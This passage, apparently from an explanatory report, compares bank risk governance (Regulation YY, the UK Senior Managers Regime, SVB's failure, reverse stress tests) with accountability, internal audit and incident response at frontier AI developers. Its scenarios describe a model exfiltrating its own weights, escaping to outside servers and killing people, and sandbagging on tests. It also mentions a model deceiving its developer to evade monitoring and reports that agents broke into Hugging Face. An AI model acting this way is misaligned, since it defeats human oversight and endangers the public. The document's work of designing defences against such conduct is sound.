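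US law requires much of this. Regulation YY, a set of Federal Reserve rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, requires a bank holding company with at least $100 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) states that the committee must report directly to the full board, meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions. It must also receive a report from the risk officer at least quarterly, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large firm.

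The officer also has some protection. For banks with $50 billion to $100 billion, a parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the officer to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. The officer's pay must also be consistent with giving an objective assessment of the bank's risks. Larger banks face the same requirements. By contrast, the Head of Preparedness role that OpenAI advertised in 2025 was within the Safety Systems team, below that team's head.

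National banks also have guidelines from their federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC (2025) expects each covered bank to have a written framework that defines the roles of front-line units, independent risk management and internal audit. The guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but in December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. So even in banking, people disagree about how large a company should be before it needs such a framework.

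### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Regulation YY requires a bank to have a risk officer, but it doesn't require a named person to be responsible for every risk. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, comes much closer. Regulators must approve a person before a bank makes them chief executive, chief risk officer or head of internal audit. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. The bank must assign certain responsibilities that regulators prescribe. It must also put every other activity under a senior manager, which helps with dangers that nobody thought to list.

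When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area if they show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. In 2018, for example, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed its main supplier properly.

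Such fines are rare, and this one was small for a senior banker. The regime probably does more good earlier, when managers ask for the staff and authority they need before accepting a responsibility in writing. Under a similar regime, an AI developer would need a named person to accept responsibility for the risk of model weights being stolen, and a named person to do the same for the risk of losing control of a model in internal use. OpenAI's public allocation of its legal duties would not be enough, because it names two of its companies rather than individuals.

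### Reverse stress testing

An ordinary stress test starts with a bad event, such as a deep recession, and works out how much the bank would lose. A reverse stress test starts with the bank's failure and works back to the causes. British regulators have required banks to do this since 2010, partly because managers who choose the bad event tend to choose one that the bank survives. A team can run the exercise in five steps:

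1. Describe the company's failure in concrete terms.
2. Ask what would have to happen just before it.
3. Ask the same question about each answer, until every chain reaches something that a manager can control or watch.
4. Give each cause to a named person, with a limit or a warning sign.
5. Ask which causes could occur together, and who would notice.

This exercise would have been alarming at Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender that failed in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank had $15.5 billion of equity at the end of 2022, and the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth $15.2 billion less than it had recorded. A team that began with "losses wipe out our equity" would have reached a forced sale of those bonds in one step and a rush of withdrawals in the next. More than 94% of the bank's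 deposits were uninsured, which gave customers good reason to rush. The treasurer could have been responsible for the bonds, the head of client business for the dependence on nervous depositors, and the finance chief for the plan to borrow cash quickly.

The same method works for an AI developer. Suppose a copy of one of its models, running on rented servers that the company can't reach, disables hospital networks in several countries, killing 400 people, and a government then shuts the company down. The table works backwards from the shutdown, with owners and limits that a developer might choose.

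| What had to go wrong | Who could own it | Limit or warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could get the hosting companies to switch the copy off | Head of incident response | Emergency contacts at the main cloud providers, tested twice a year |
| The weights left the company's network unnoticed | Head of security | A daily cap on data leaving the machines that store weights |
| The model could read its own weights while it worked | Head of research infrastructure | No AI agent has an account that opens weight storage |
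| The model worked on internal systems without close supervision | Executive who approves internal deployment | Signed approval for each model and each kind of use |
| Tests had not shown that the model might try to escape | Head of evaluations | Results of self-copying tests, including signs that the model is holding back |

Some of the limits follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, the model can compress them to 500, and staff review unusual transfers once a week. The cap on outgoing data has to be below about 71 gigabytes a day (500 ÷ 7), or a whole copy could leave between reviews. If researchers need a higher cap, staff have to review transfers more often. Either way, the head of security makes a decision that an auditor can later check.

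Safety frameworks usually work in the opposite direction from a reverse stress test. They start from a model's capability and work forward to the harm it could cause, so they can miss causes unrelated to capability, such as an out-of-date telephone list. A reverse stress test can also miss causes, because the people running it may stop at a comfortable one. Middle managers will readily write "security failed" but may hesitate to add "because the chief executive overruled the head of security". A chief risk officer who reports to the board is a good person to lead the exercise, since the officer isn't responsible for any of the causes and can report an awkward answer to directors.

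### Silicon Valley Bank's eight months without a risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. Supervisors examined its governance in early 2022, and they and the bank concluded that its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, lacked the experience for a bank of that size. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reported that Izurieta stepped down on 29 April 2022 and took an advisory role that included helping to find her successor.

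The bank didn't fill the post until December. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers ran the department, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its 2023 review of the failure. Many of the officers were new and still making their first assessments. Supervisors could have cited the bank for breaking Regulation YY, but decided not to because it was searching for a replacement.

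| Date | What happened | Chief risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | The bank breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk, on and off | In post |
| April 2022 | It changed its assumptions about deposits, which dealt with the breach on paper | Leaving |
| July 2022 | It began to fail its own tests of whether it had enough ready cash | None |
| November 2022 | Managers first gave the board a proper account of the cash problem | None |
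| December 2022 | The search for a new officer ended | Newly appointed |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdrew about $42 billion | In post |
| 10 March 2023 | Regulators closed the bank | In post |

The dates only weakly support blaming the failure on the vacancy. The bank had bought most of its bonds by the end of 2021, and it had breached its limits for years while it had a risk officer. Neither that officer nor the board had noticed that a year-long programme to improve risk management wasn't working. The vacancy could have mattered more in 2022, when managers removed the bank's protection against rising interest rates and made its stress tests less cautious. A strong officer might have objected to both decisions, though we can't tell whether anyone would have listened.

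The reviewers were also cautious about causes. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* says it is "quite difficult" to separate them using a single event. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) says the reviewers had less than seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight. They were judging their own institution, although nobody who had directly supervised the bank took part. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve hired an outside party to review the failure again, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

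Better evidence about the bank's structure comes from a letter that its supervisors sent on 31 May 2022, a month into the vacancy. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator had found that:

- the board's risk committee had held no private sessions with the chief risk officer;
- directors relied heavily on the chief executive to judge how well the risk officer and the chief auditor were performing;
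- the bank's policies didn't make clear who owned its risk limits, or who approved a risk owner's plan for fixing a serious breach;
- managers' risk committees could only advise, and left decisions largely to committees in the business lines;
- internal auditors had left the risk department out of their plans for both 2020 and 2021.

Even before Izurieta left, the bank had a risk officer, a risk committee and an audit department, but the supervisors found all three ineffective. A developer that copied this structure could easily get the same result. The details that supervisors criticised, such as who assesses the officer and whether directors ever meet the officer alone, take little effort to get right but are easy to neglect.

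OpenAI went longer than the bank without a permanent head for the role. Its head of preparedness post had no permanent holder for about ten months, from spring 2025 to February 2026, and like the bank it divided the work among existing staff. The two posts aren't equivalent, and OpenAI's gap didn't end in disaster. But the bank's supervisors knew about the vacancy and had the power to act on it, while no regulator had an equivalent of Regulation YY to enforce against OpenAI.

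### AI developers and the three lines

Anthropic and OpenAI both have people who do the first-line and second-line work of the three lines model, but the roles are less separate than at a bank.

| Role in a bank | Nearest match at Anthropic | Nearest match at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner (first line) | Teams that build and release models | Teams that build and release models |
| Chief risk officer and staff (second line) | Responsible Scaling Officer, and employees who criticise draft Risk Reports | Safety Advisory Group |
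| Board risk committee | Safety and risk committee | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Internal audit (third line) | Yearly outside review of whether staff followed procedures | None in the Preparedness Framework |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than a typical second line, because the officer approves launches as well as overseeing the policy. The officer is therefore hard to ignore, but nobody in a comparable position challenges the officer's own approvals. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, can challenge a launch but not stop one, and the leadership it advises chooses its members. Supervisors criticised Silicon Valley Bank for relying on advisory committees of this kind. OpenAI's arrangement is somewhat better than the bank's, because its framework makes clear who takes the final decision.

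In 2024 an Anthropic researcher mapped the lines differently, counting the board, supported by the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners, as the company's third line because these people had not developed or carried out the plans they were judging. A critic replied that the board wasn't independent, because it then consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person, and the chief executive had certainly helped to develop the plans. The defence was that directors chosen by the trust would be in the majority by that November, but this didn't happen until April 2026.

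The critic's point is weaker now that the trust fills four of the seven seats, but it partly holds. The chief executive is still a director, and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, according to the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026. Even a board made up entirely of outsiders couldn't be the third line in the banking sense. Internal auditors are full-time staff who read logs, take samples and interview employees, and they report to the board. If a company treats its board as the third line, directors have to judge the managers' account without anyone having tested it first.

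There is little public evidence that the specialist AI companies have a chief risk officer or an internal audit department. Neither Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes either, although a company can have an audit department without mentioning it in a safety policy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all have internal auditors, overseen by their boards' audit committees. Internal auditors traditionally check financial controls, computer security and legal compliance, and the four companies have published little about whether theirs have ever tested a frontier safety framework.

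Going public doesn't necessarily fill this gap. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list its shares, does not.

### A design for internal audit at a frontier developer

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, made an early case for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Schuett argued that developers didn't seem to follow best practice in managing risk, and that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone noticing. Internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture and give whistleblowers someone to contact. Schuett also warned that auditors slow people down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are useful only if they are good enough to recognise a bad practice.

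Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turned this case into a set of design choices. Part of their aim was to help developers meet the European code's expectation that someone be responsible for assurance, meaning evidence that risk controls work. They found little sign that existing outside checks, such as capability tests and security certificates, covered how a whole company is governed.

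Their design divides an auditor's work into three levels. The table applies each level to the escaped model in the reverse stress test and gives their ratings of how quickly findings go out of date and how much the work costs.

| Level | What an auditor might ask | How quickly findings age | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Would the company's tests reveal a model that can copy itself? | Quickly | High |
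| System | Does the cap on outgoing data work, and does anyone answer the alarm? | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right executive approve internal use, with the right information? | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits are the cheapest kind, so a company might do no others. Gomez and colleagues warn against this, citing Equifax, the credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but its staff hadn't fixed a security flaw they knew about.

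In this design a chief audit executive runs the department and proposes a yearly plan of audits, which the board approves. The department reports to the board and stays separate from the product and safety teams. At OpenAI, the department could reasonably send its findings to the Safety and Security Committee, because that committee can halt a release. Anthropic's could send them to its safety and risk committee, with a copy to the trust. A reporting line isn't enough by itself. Silicon Valley Bank's chief auditor dealt with the board's audit committee, but the committee relied on the chief executive to assess the auditor's work.

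The company can staff its internal audit department with employees, an outside firm, or a mixture. Employees can work inside the company's security systems and learn how its teams behave, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Someone who moves over from a safety team also needs a waiting period before auditing controls they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to secrets that the company may not want to share. Gomez and colleagues think a mixture usually works best, with a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can also change the arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, began by outsourcing its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

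Access is harder to settle, because auditors normally have the right to see everything, and at an AI developer "everything" includes model weights. The proposal sorts information into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes;
- procedural, such as the instructions for running a safety test;
- operational, such as interviews and records of incidents;
- technical, such as system logs, test results and the weights themselves.

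Organisation charts carry little security risk, so auditors should get them. Interviews and incident records are more sensitive, but without them an auditor can learn only what staff are supposed to do. For technical material, the company could provide a secure room, limit how much an auditor can look up, or open the files for a fixed period. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, limited, temporary access to the internal reasoning of two models. If the company refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

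Internal audits are slow, which seriously limits their use. High-risk areas in most industries get an audit about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three major models would come out between yearly audits. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues suggest for emergencies take six to eight weeks. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after deciding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, so an internal audit department could not have finished a rapid review of that decision before the launch. The department could still have told the board months earlier whether the company's process for making such decisions worked, and automated checks could have tested the security controls every day.

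The proposal is also only a design, based on auditing standards and experience in other industries, and includes no results from a trial at an AI company. The most relevant experience so far comes from outside reviews, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, in which the reviewers see only what the company agrees to show them.

### Three objections to copying banks

Some critics doubt that banking methods can work for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. Banks have decades of data on unpaid loans, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. This is a good argument against copying some of what banks do, such as setting aside an exact amount of capital against a risk. A risk officer who put the yearly chance of losing control of a model at 0.3% would be guessing, with no data to justify such a precise figure.

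But banks don't have good data on their worst scenarios either. In 2008, according to estimates that the Federal Reserve cites, Wachovia lost about $10 billion of deposits over eight days and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days, a little over $1 billion a day each. Silicon Valley Bank lost more than 30 times as much in one day, so a forecast based on the two earlier runs would have been badly wrong. Banks still make someone responsible for planning for a run on deposits. The methods that suit AI best, reverse stress tests and audits of safeguards, don't require a probability either. An auditor can find that a safeguard doesn't work without knowing how likely it is to be needed.

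The objection still leaves the problem of how to divide money between scenarios. A risk officer who can't say whether a pandemic or an escaped model is more likely has no firm basis for spending more to prepare for one than the other. As a rough substitute for probability estimates, the officer can count how many independent safeguards would have to fail before each disaster, and spend first on the one with the fewest. The count can mislead, since safeguards that look independent sometimes fail together, but it gives the officer and the board something definite to argue about.

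Others worry about competence, because few auditors understand frontier models and few people with that expertise want to become auditors. This is a strong objection to model-level audits. A generalist checking signatures and dates would almost certainly have missed the understatement that METR found in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Hiring specialists for particular audits helps, but they come from a small group of organisations that depend on developers for access to models, which gives them some reason to soften their criticism.

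The objection is much weaker for the other two levels. A competent network auditor who knows nothing about machine learning can find out whether the machines used for a dangerous test can reach the open internet. That information would have been useful before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Silicon Valley Bank's auditors worked in a field with a long professional tradition, and they still failed to examine the risk department for two years running. Their main mistake was in choosing what to audit, and a stubborn generalist might have avoided it.

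The complaint about paperwork has the best evidence, much of it from banking. Silicon Valley Bank hired consultants to compare its risk management with the federal rules, adopted a plan to close the gaps, and two years later was still listing them. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve found that the bank's board often treated these findings as a compliance exercise. Supervisors were also slow, spending more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its main weaknesses. The bank collapsed before they could deliver it. An AI developer could repeat these failures while also taking its safety researchers away from their work to fill in forms.

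The best reply is that many of the findings were correct, and the bank could leave them unresolved without giving anything up. The Federal Reserve reviewers thought supervisors could have restricted the bank's risk-taking until it fixed the problems. A developer can write similar restrictions into its own rules. This would also limit paperwork, because auditors would have to concentrate on findings serious enough to justify stopping an activity. For instance, if auditors found that the cap on outgoing data didn't work and the head of security missed the deadline to fix it, AI agents would lose access to the machines that store the weights until the cap worked.

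## Who takes charge when a scenario begins

Launch approvals, board votes and audits happen before anything has gone wrong, when people have days or weeks to think. Once a scenario begins, somebody has to act within minutes or hours, usually with poor information. A company can be good at approvals and audits and still have nobody assigned to take charge once a scenario begins.

Suppose a model in training seems to be copying its own weights to an outside server at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The people who isolate the training machines and limit how much data can leave them are responsible for preventing this. A response plan is for when they have failed, and it specifies who looks at the alarm, who can cut the connection, who can stop the training run, and who calls the company that owns the server.

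Suppose stopping the run for a few hours costs $2 million, one such alarm in 200 is genuine, and stopping in time would avert $1 billion of damage. Ignoring an alarm has an expected cost of $5 million, so the engineer on duty should stop the run. But an engineer who follows this rule will be wrong 199 times out of 200, at a cost of nearly $400 million. Few people would do that on their own initiative. Engineers need written permission in advance and a promise that false alarms won't count against them.

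### The stages of a response

Companies divide up a response in different ways, but it usually involves six stages.

| Stage | What someone has to decide | Who needs the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether to raise the alarm | Anyone who sees a problem, without asking a manager |
| Classification | What kind of incident it is, and how serious | A duty officer, who can treat it as severe until the evidence shows otherwise |
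| Escalation | Who joins the response | An incident commander, who can call in staff from any team |
| Containment | What to switch off or disconnect | The commander, or the engineer on duty if the commander doesn't answer |
| Notice | Which authorities to tell, and when | A named lawyer or compliance officer, who doesn't need commercial approval |
| Review | What went wrong and what must change | Someone who didn't run the response and who reports to the board |

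The term "incident commander" comes from the fire service and means the one person who directs a response, whatever their normal rank. In the 3 a.m. case, security engineers might want to leave the connection open a little longer to learn where the data is going, researchers might want to save the training run, and lawyers might want to preserve evidence. These are all reasonable, but somebody has to choose between them quickly.

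How to contain an incident depends on where the model is. If a customer is using a released model to plan an attack, staff can close the account, restrict the model's tools or return everyone to an older version. If the danger comes from a model working inside the company, staff have to revoke its access or stop the run. If thieves have the weights, the company can't switch the stolen model off and can do little except warn others, so the commander needs not only engineers but also staff who know governments and hosting companies.

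Restarting a run should require more authority than stopping it, because a mistaken restart can undo the containment, while a mistaken stop only delays the run by a few hours. A sensible rule would let a single person on duty stop a run, but allow only someone more senior who has seen the evidence to restart it.

### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI outlines its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its Frontier Governance Framework. A warning can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then assess whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, decide how severe it is and notify the appropriate internal teams. Response teams look for the cause and contain the damage. Afterwards OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", an optional step that tired staff could easily skip when another launch is close.

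The outline covers all six stages but doesn't identify who is in charge of any of them. It leaves open who declares an incident, who leads the response teams, who can order a shutdown and who signs the report to the government. The same OpenAI document does list who may propose changes to the framework, including the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel.

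OpenAI gave a few more details in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers. It said that its plans set thresholds for escalation, and that it has "response leads" and on-call rotations across several functions. An employee who notices something alarming outside working hours should therefore have someone to call. It is still unclear whether a response lead can overrule a research manager.

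OpenAI discloses even less about its separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. It says the plan may cover some of the incidents it has to report, and that its security programme includes round-the-clock incident response. It doesn't explain how staff choose between the two plans or who leads when both apply. In the 3 a.m. case, each response lead could reasonably assume the other had taken charge.

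### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an earlier edition of the index, found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic. The next month, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it responds to safety incidents. The law was probably part of the reason Anthropic published it.

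Under the framework, staff look for "AI Events" and decide whether any is a serious or critical incident. They notify an AI Incident Commander, assemble a team that includes subject experts, and report to the authorities within the legal deadlines. This is the clearest public sign at any of the three companies of a single role for taking charge. The Future of Life Institute, which describes the procedure, doesn't report who holds the role or whether the commander can withdraw a model without an executive's approval.

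Anthropic also has crisis protocols for acts of violence or terrorism that are already public. According to Anthropic, staff check whether its Claude models produced anything harmful related to the attack, follow the news for details such as the attacker's identity, and coordinate with other companies. These steps could help after a biological attack, but only once it was in the news, which for a contagious disease could be weeks after the pathogen was released.

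In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "response plan" still means a plan to prepare for more dangerous future models, not to handle an emergency. Google also mentions detecting, responding to and reporting incidents, but mainly as a source of lessons for its risk assessments.

The current version, published in April 2026, also has less detail about who decides. In February 2025 Google gave examples of the councils that would approve response plans. It now refers to "the appropriate governance function" and says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but doesn't publish the allocation. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section "thin". Google may well have detailed emergency procedures, since it runs some of the world's largest online services, but outsiders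 can't tell from the framework who would use them if a model got out of control.

### Stopping a run or withdrawing a model

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads a response? | "Response leads", not named | AI Incident Commander, not named | Not stated in its framework |
| Who can stop risky activity at once? | Teams that receive the most serious monitoring alerts | No emergency rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Not stated in its framework |
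| Who can withdraw a released model at once? | The chief executive or a designated person, by inference from its launch rules | Not settled in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Not stated in its framework |
| Are there deputies? | On-call rotations, with no names | None mentioned in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Not stated in its framework |

OpenAI's rule of pausing an activity if staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes would work well in the 3 a.m. case. It doesn't settle who can withdraw a product that hundreds of millions of people use. That decision is much more expensive and probably belongs to the chief executive.

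In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, because the new version flattered users too much. This shows that OpenAI can withdraw a model. It is weaker evidence of how quickly someone would decide to do so in an emergency such as a cyberattack, when there would be less time to deliberate.

Requiring two Anthropic executives to approve a launch is a useful check, but requiring both to approve a shutdown would be dangerous if one couldn't be reached. Anthropic's published policy doesn't specify whether either executive could order a withdrawal alone. The company could fix this by adding one sentence that allows either of them, or the AI Incident Commander, to suspend a model until both executives have reviewed the evidence.

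A government can also force a withdrawal. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. A developer therefore needs someone who can carry out such an order quickly and who knows which customers depend on the model. Because the government made the decision, the episode doesn't show who at Anthropic would otherwise have made it.

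The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. It recommended clear decision-making authority and an executive risk officer.

Naming a deputy is a simple way to reduce the chance that an emergency begins with nobody in charge. If a commander is unreachable 5% of the time, that will happen in one emergency in 20. If a deputy is also unreachable 5% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, the figure falls to one in 400. In practice the absences may coincide, for example when both attend the same company retreat, so a duty roster should keep at least one of them reachable. The deputy also needs the same written powers as the commander, so that they can act when the commander can't be reached.

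### Exercises

A plan that nobody has practised can fail for dull reasons, such as an expired password or a contact who has left the company. The survey for the index therefore asked developers which of five emergency measures they had in place:

- a way to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year, including on models used internally;
- a way to restrict a model's abilities worldwide, tested in the same way;
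- at least one full live drill in the past year;
- a written plan with a threshold for starting it, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster;
- 24-hour contacts at the relevant government agencies for particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company to tick all five, and the index lists incident response among its strengths. But Z.ai has published no safety framework that would let outsiders check its answers, and the index gave it a failing grade for governance and accountability.

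OpenAI and Anthropic both chose "Other". OpenAI described its rollback, plans and on-call staff, but did not mention a live drill. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. The index shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta, though companies were free to skip questions. These companies may have held drills without announcing them, since a detailed account could help an attacker. But publishing the date of the last drill and whether the person on duty managed to stop a model would reveal little that an attacker could use.

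The most useful drill would start at an awkward hour and involve a model that the company uses internally. Stopping an internal training run would test whether a junior employee will interrupt a senior researcher's work and whether the researcher will accept it. Rolling back a public chatbot would be a less useful test because engineers already use the same system for ordinary faults.

### Reporting deadlines

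Californian and New York law both require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The Future of Life Institute summarises the definition as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
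- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report such an incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act gives 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

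The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies that have signed it between two and 15 days to send a first report on an incident, depending on how serious it is. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also keep the records for at least five years.

A developer can easily miss the shorter deadlines if it hasn't chosen an owner in advance. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, staff learn enough to believe that a critical incident has occurred, but nobody on duty is allowed to classify it. By the time a manager arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, 55 of New York's 72 hours have passed. If lives were in immediate danger, the 24-hour deadline expired at 2 a.m. on Sunday. Delaying the classification doesn't extend New York's deadline, because the clock starts once the company has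 good grounds to believe that an incident has occurred.

Under the European code, a company's incident report has to describe the sequence of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and what the company has done in response. Researchers, security engineers and lawyers will each know some of this, so the person who writes the report needs the power to demand answers from all of them. That person shouldn't also be the incident commander, who will be busy containing the incident.

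If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the event appears to fit none of the four descriptions in the legal definition, so neither state's deadline would apply. A warning would be most useful at this point, because the authorities might still catch the thieves before they use the model. Somebody at the company therefore needs permission to give notice that the law doesn't require. OpenAI says it considers whether other outreach is advisable even when it has no duty to report, but it doesn't say who decides. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it sets no deadline.

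Other developers may need a warning too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed, through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and worrying capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what they had shared.

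The index also records that OpenAI has no written requirement to notify any outside body. This is hard to reconcile with the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI commits to reporting incidents to the appropriate authorities within the required deadlines. The entry cites a survey answer, which may have been about voluntary commitments rather than legal duties.

### How staff can go past their managers

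The first person to notice a problem may report to a manager whose launch the problem would delay. Anthropic offers its employees three main ways to raise AI safety concerns: an emergency alerting system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions and less urgent concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The third channel has the most detailed public rules. Employees can report by name or anonymously, and don't have to go through the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly, take corrective action if it confirms the report, and document what it found. It also promises to protect the employee from retaliation.

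The board's quarterly updates include reports that Anthropic couldn't substantiate. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. But a serious allegation that is still unconfirmed could take about three months to reach the directors. Anthropic could shorten that delay by sending the board any report that would involve a material safety risk if true.

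A board member must also receive any complaint about the officer's own conduct, so the officer can't quietly dismiss it. But the policy doesn't expressly bar the officer from receiving the complaint or helping to investigate it. That might worry an employee who wants to stay anonymous, because the details of a complaint often reveal who made it.

In February 2026, Anthropic updated its separate procedure for these reports, adding more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Informal questions should be especially useful under this policy because so many of its terms depend on judgment, and an employee may be unsure whether a decision broke the rules and reluctant to accuse anyone.

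OpenAI publishes its policy on raising concerns and gives the board, the legal department and human resources each a role in handling reports. Meta's arrangement is less independent. It told the Future of Life Institute that under a protocol it was still developing, all reports about catastrophic risk would ultimately go to an internal governance body, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the division that builds Meta's most advanced models, so he would be among those receiving a complaint that he was rushing a launch.

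OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the institute that the staff who handle whistleblowing can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. They also said their policies cover credible safety concerns, including loss of control, even when no specific rule has been broken. But the only timetable any of them gave was to acknowledge a report within seven days and provide an update within 30. That is reasonable for a complaint about a manager, but far too slow if a model is copying itself to another server. Anthropic says its emergency system is for harmful uses of its services, which doesn't obviously include a model misbehaving inside the company. An employee who sees that happen should be able to contact the AI Incident Commander directly, and should know in advance how to do so.

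## What the law requires and what published frameworks show

Companies created most of the roles described so far voluntarily, and could abolish many of them as easily. Three sets of rules limit that freedom: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Only the European code describes which kinds of manager should hold which responsibilities. The two American laws mainly require a developer to publish its own arrangements and follow them.

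### The European code's four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists four: testing models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping models secure. None directly requires a company to assign responsibilities. That requirement comes from the code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act.

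The *Safety & Security Chapter*, cited here from the Future of Life Institute's copy, commits companies that sign it to defining four responsibilities across all levels of the organisation, and describes a standard arrangement for each.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the standard arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee, or an independent council or board |
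| Ownership | Managing the risks, and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research, with narrower duties for managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking the risk work, including carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
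| Assurance | Giving the board evidence that the risk work is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function or an equivalent |

This is the three lines model, with a board committee above it. Ownership is the first line, monitoring the second and assurance the third.

The code makes the head of research or product the owner, not the head of safety. If a model in training starts copying its weights to an outside server, the head of research is responsible for letting it happen and for the response. This makes sense because that person can change how the company trains models, while a safety specialist usually has to ask for changes. OpenAI took the opposite approach in 2025, when it advertised for a safety specialist to run its preparedness strategy "end-to-end". The European arrangement is risky because the owner also wants the model finished, so it works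 only if the executive who monitors the owner is truly independent.

The code also requires a company's management bodies to oversee the staff, money, information and computing power that these people get. Including computing power is sensible, given the reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the share it had been promised. But the code requires only that these resources be "appropriate" to the risks, and sets no minimum for any of them. Another measure, on risk culture, suggests using anonymous surveys to check whether staff are comfortable raising concerns.

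Companies have a good deal of freedom in how they meet these commitments. The standard arrangement is a safe harbour, which means a company that follows it can presume it has defined responsibilities properly. A company may also choose a different arrangement that suits its structure. Smaller companies can use a simpler one, such as giving oversight to a single director. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, has a chapter on risk responsibility, so developers don't have to write their own from scratch.

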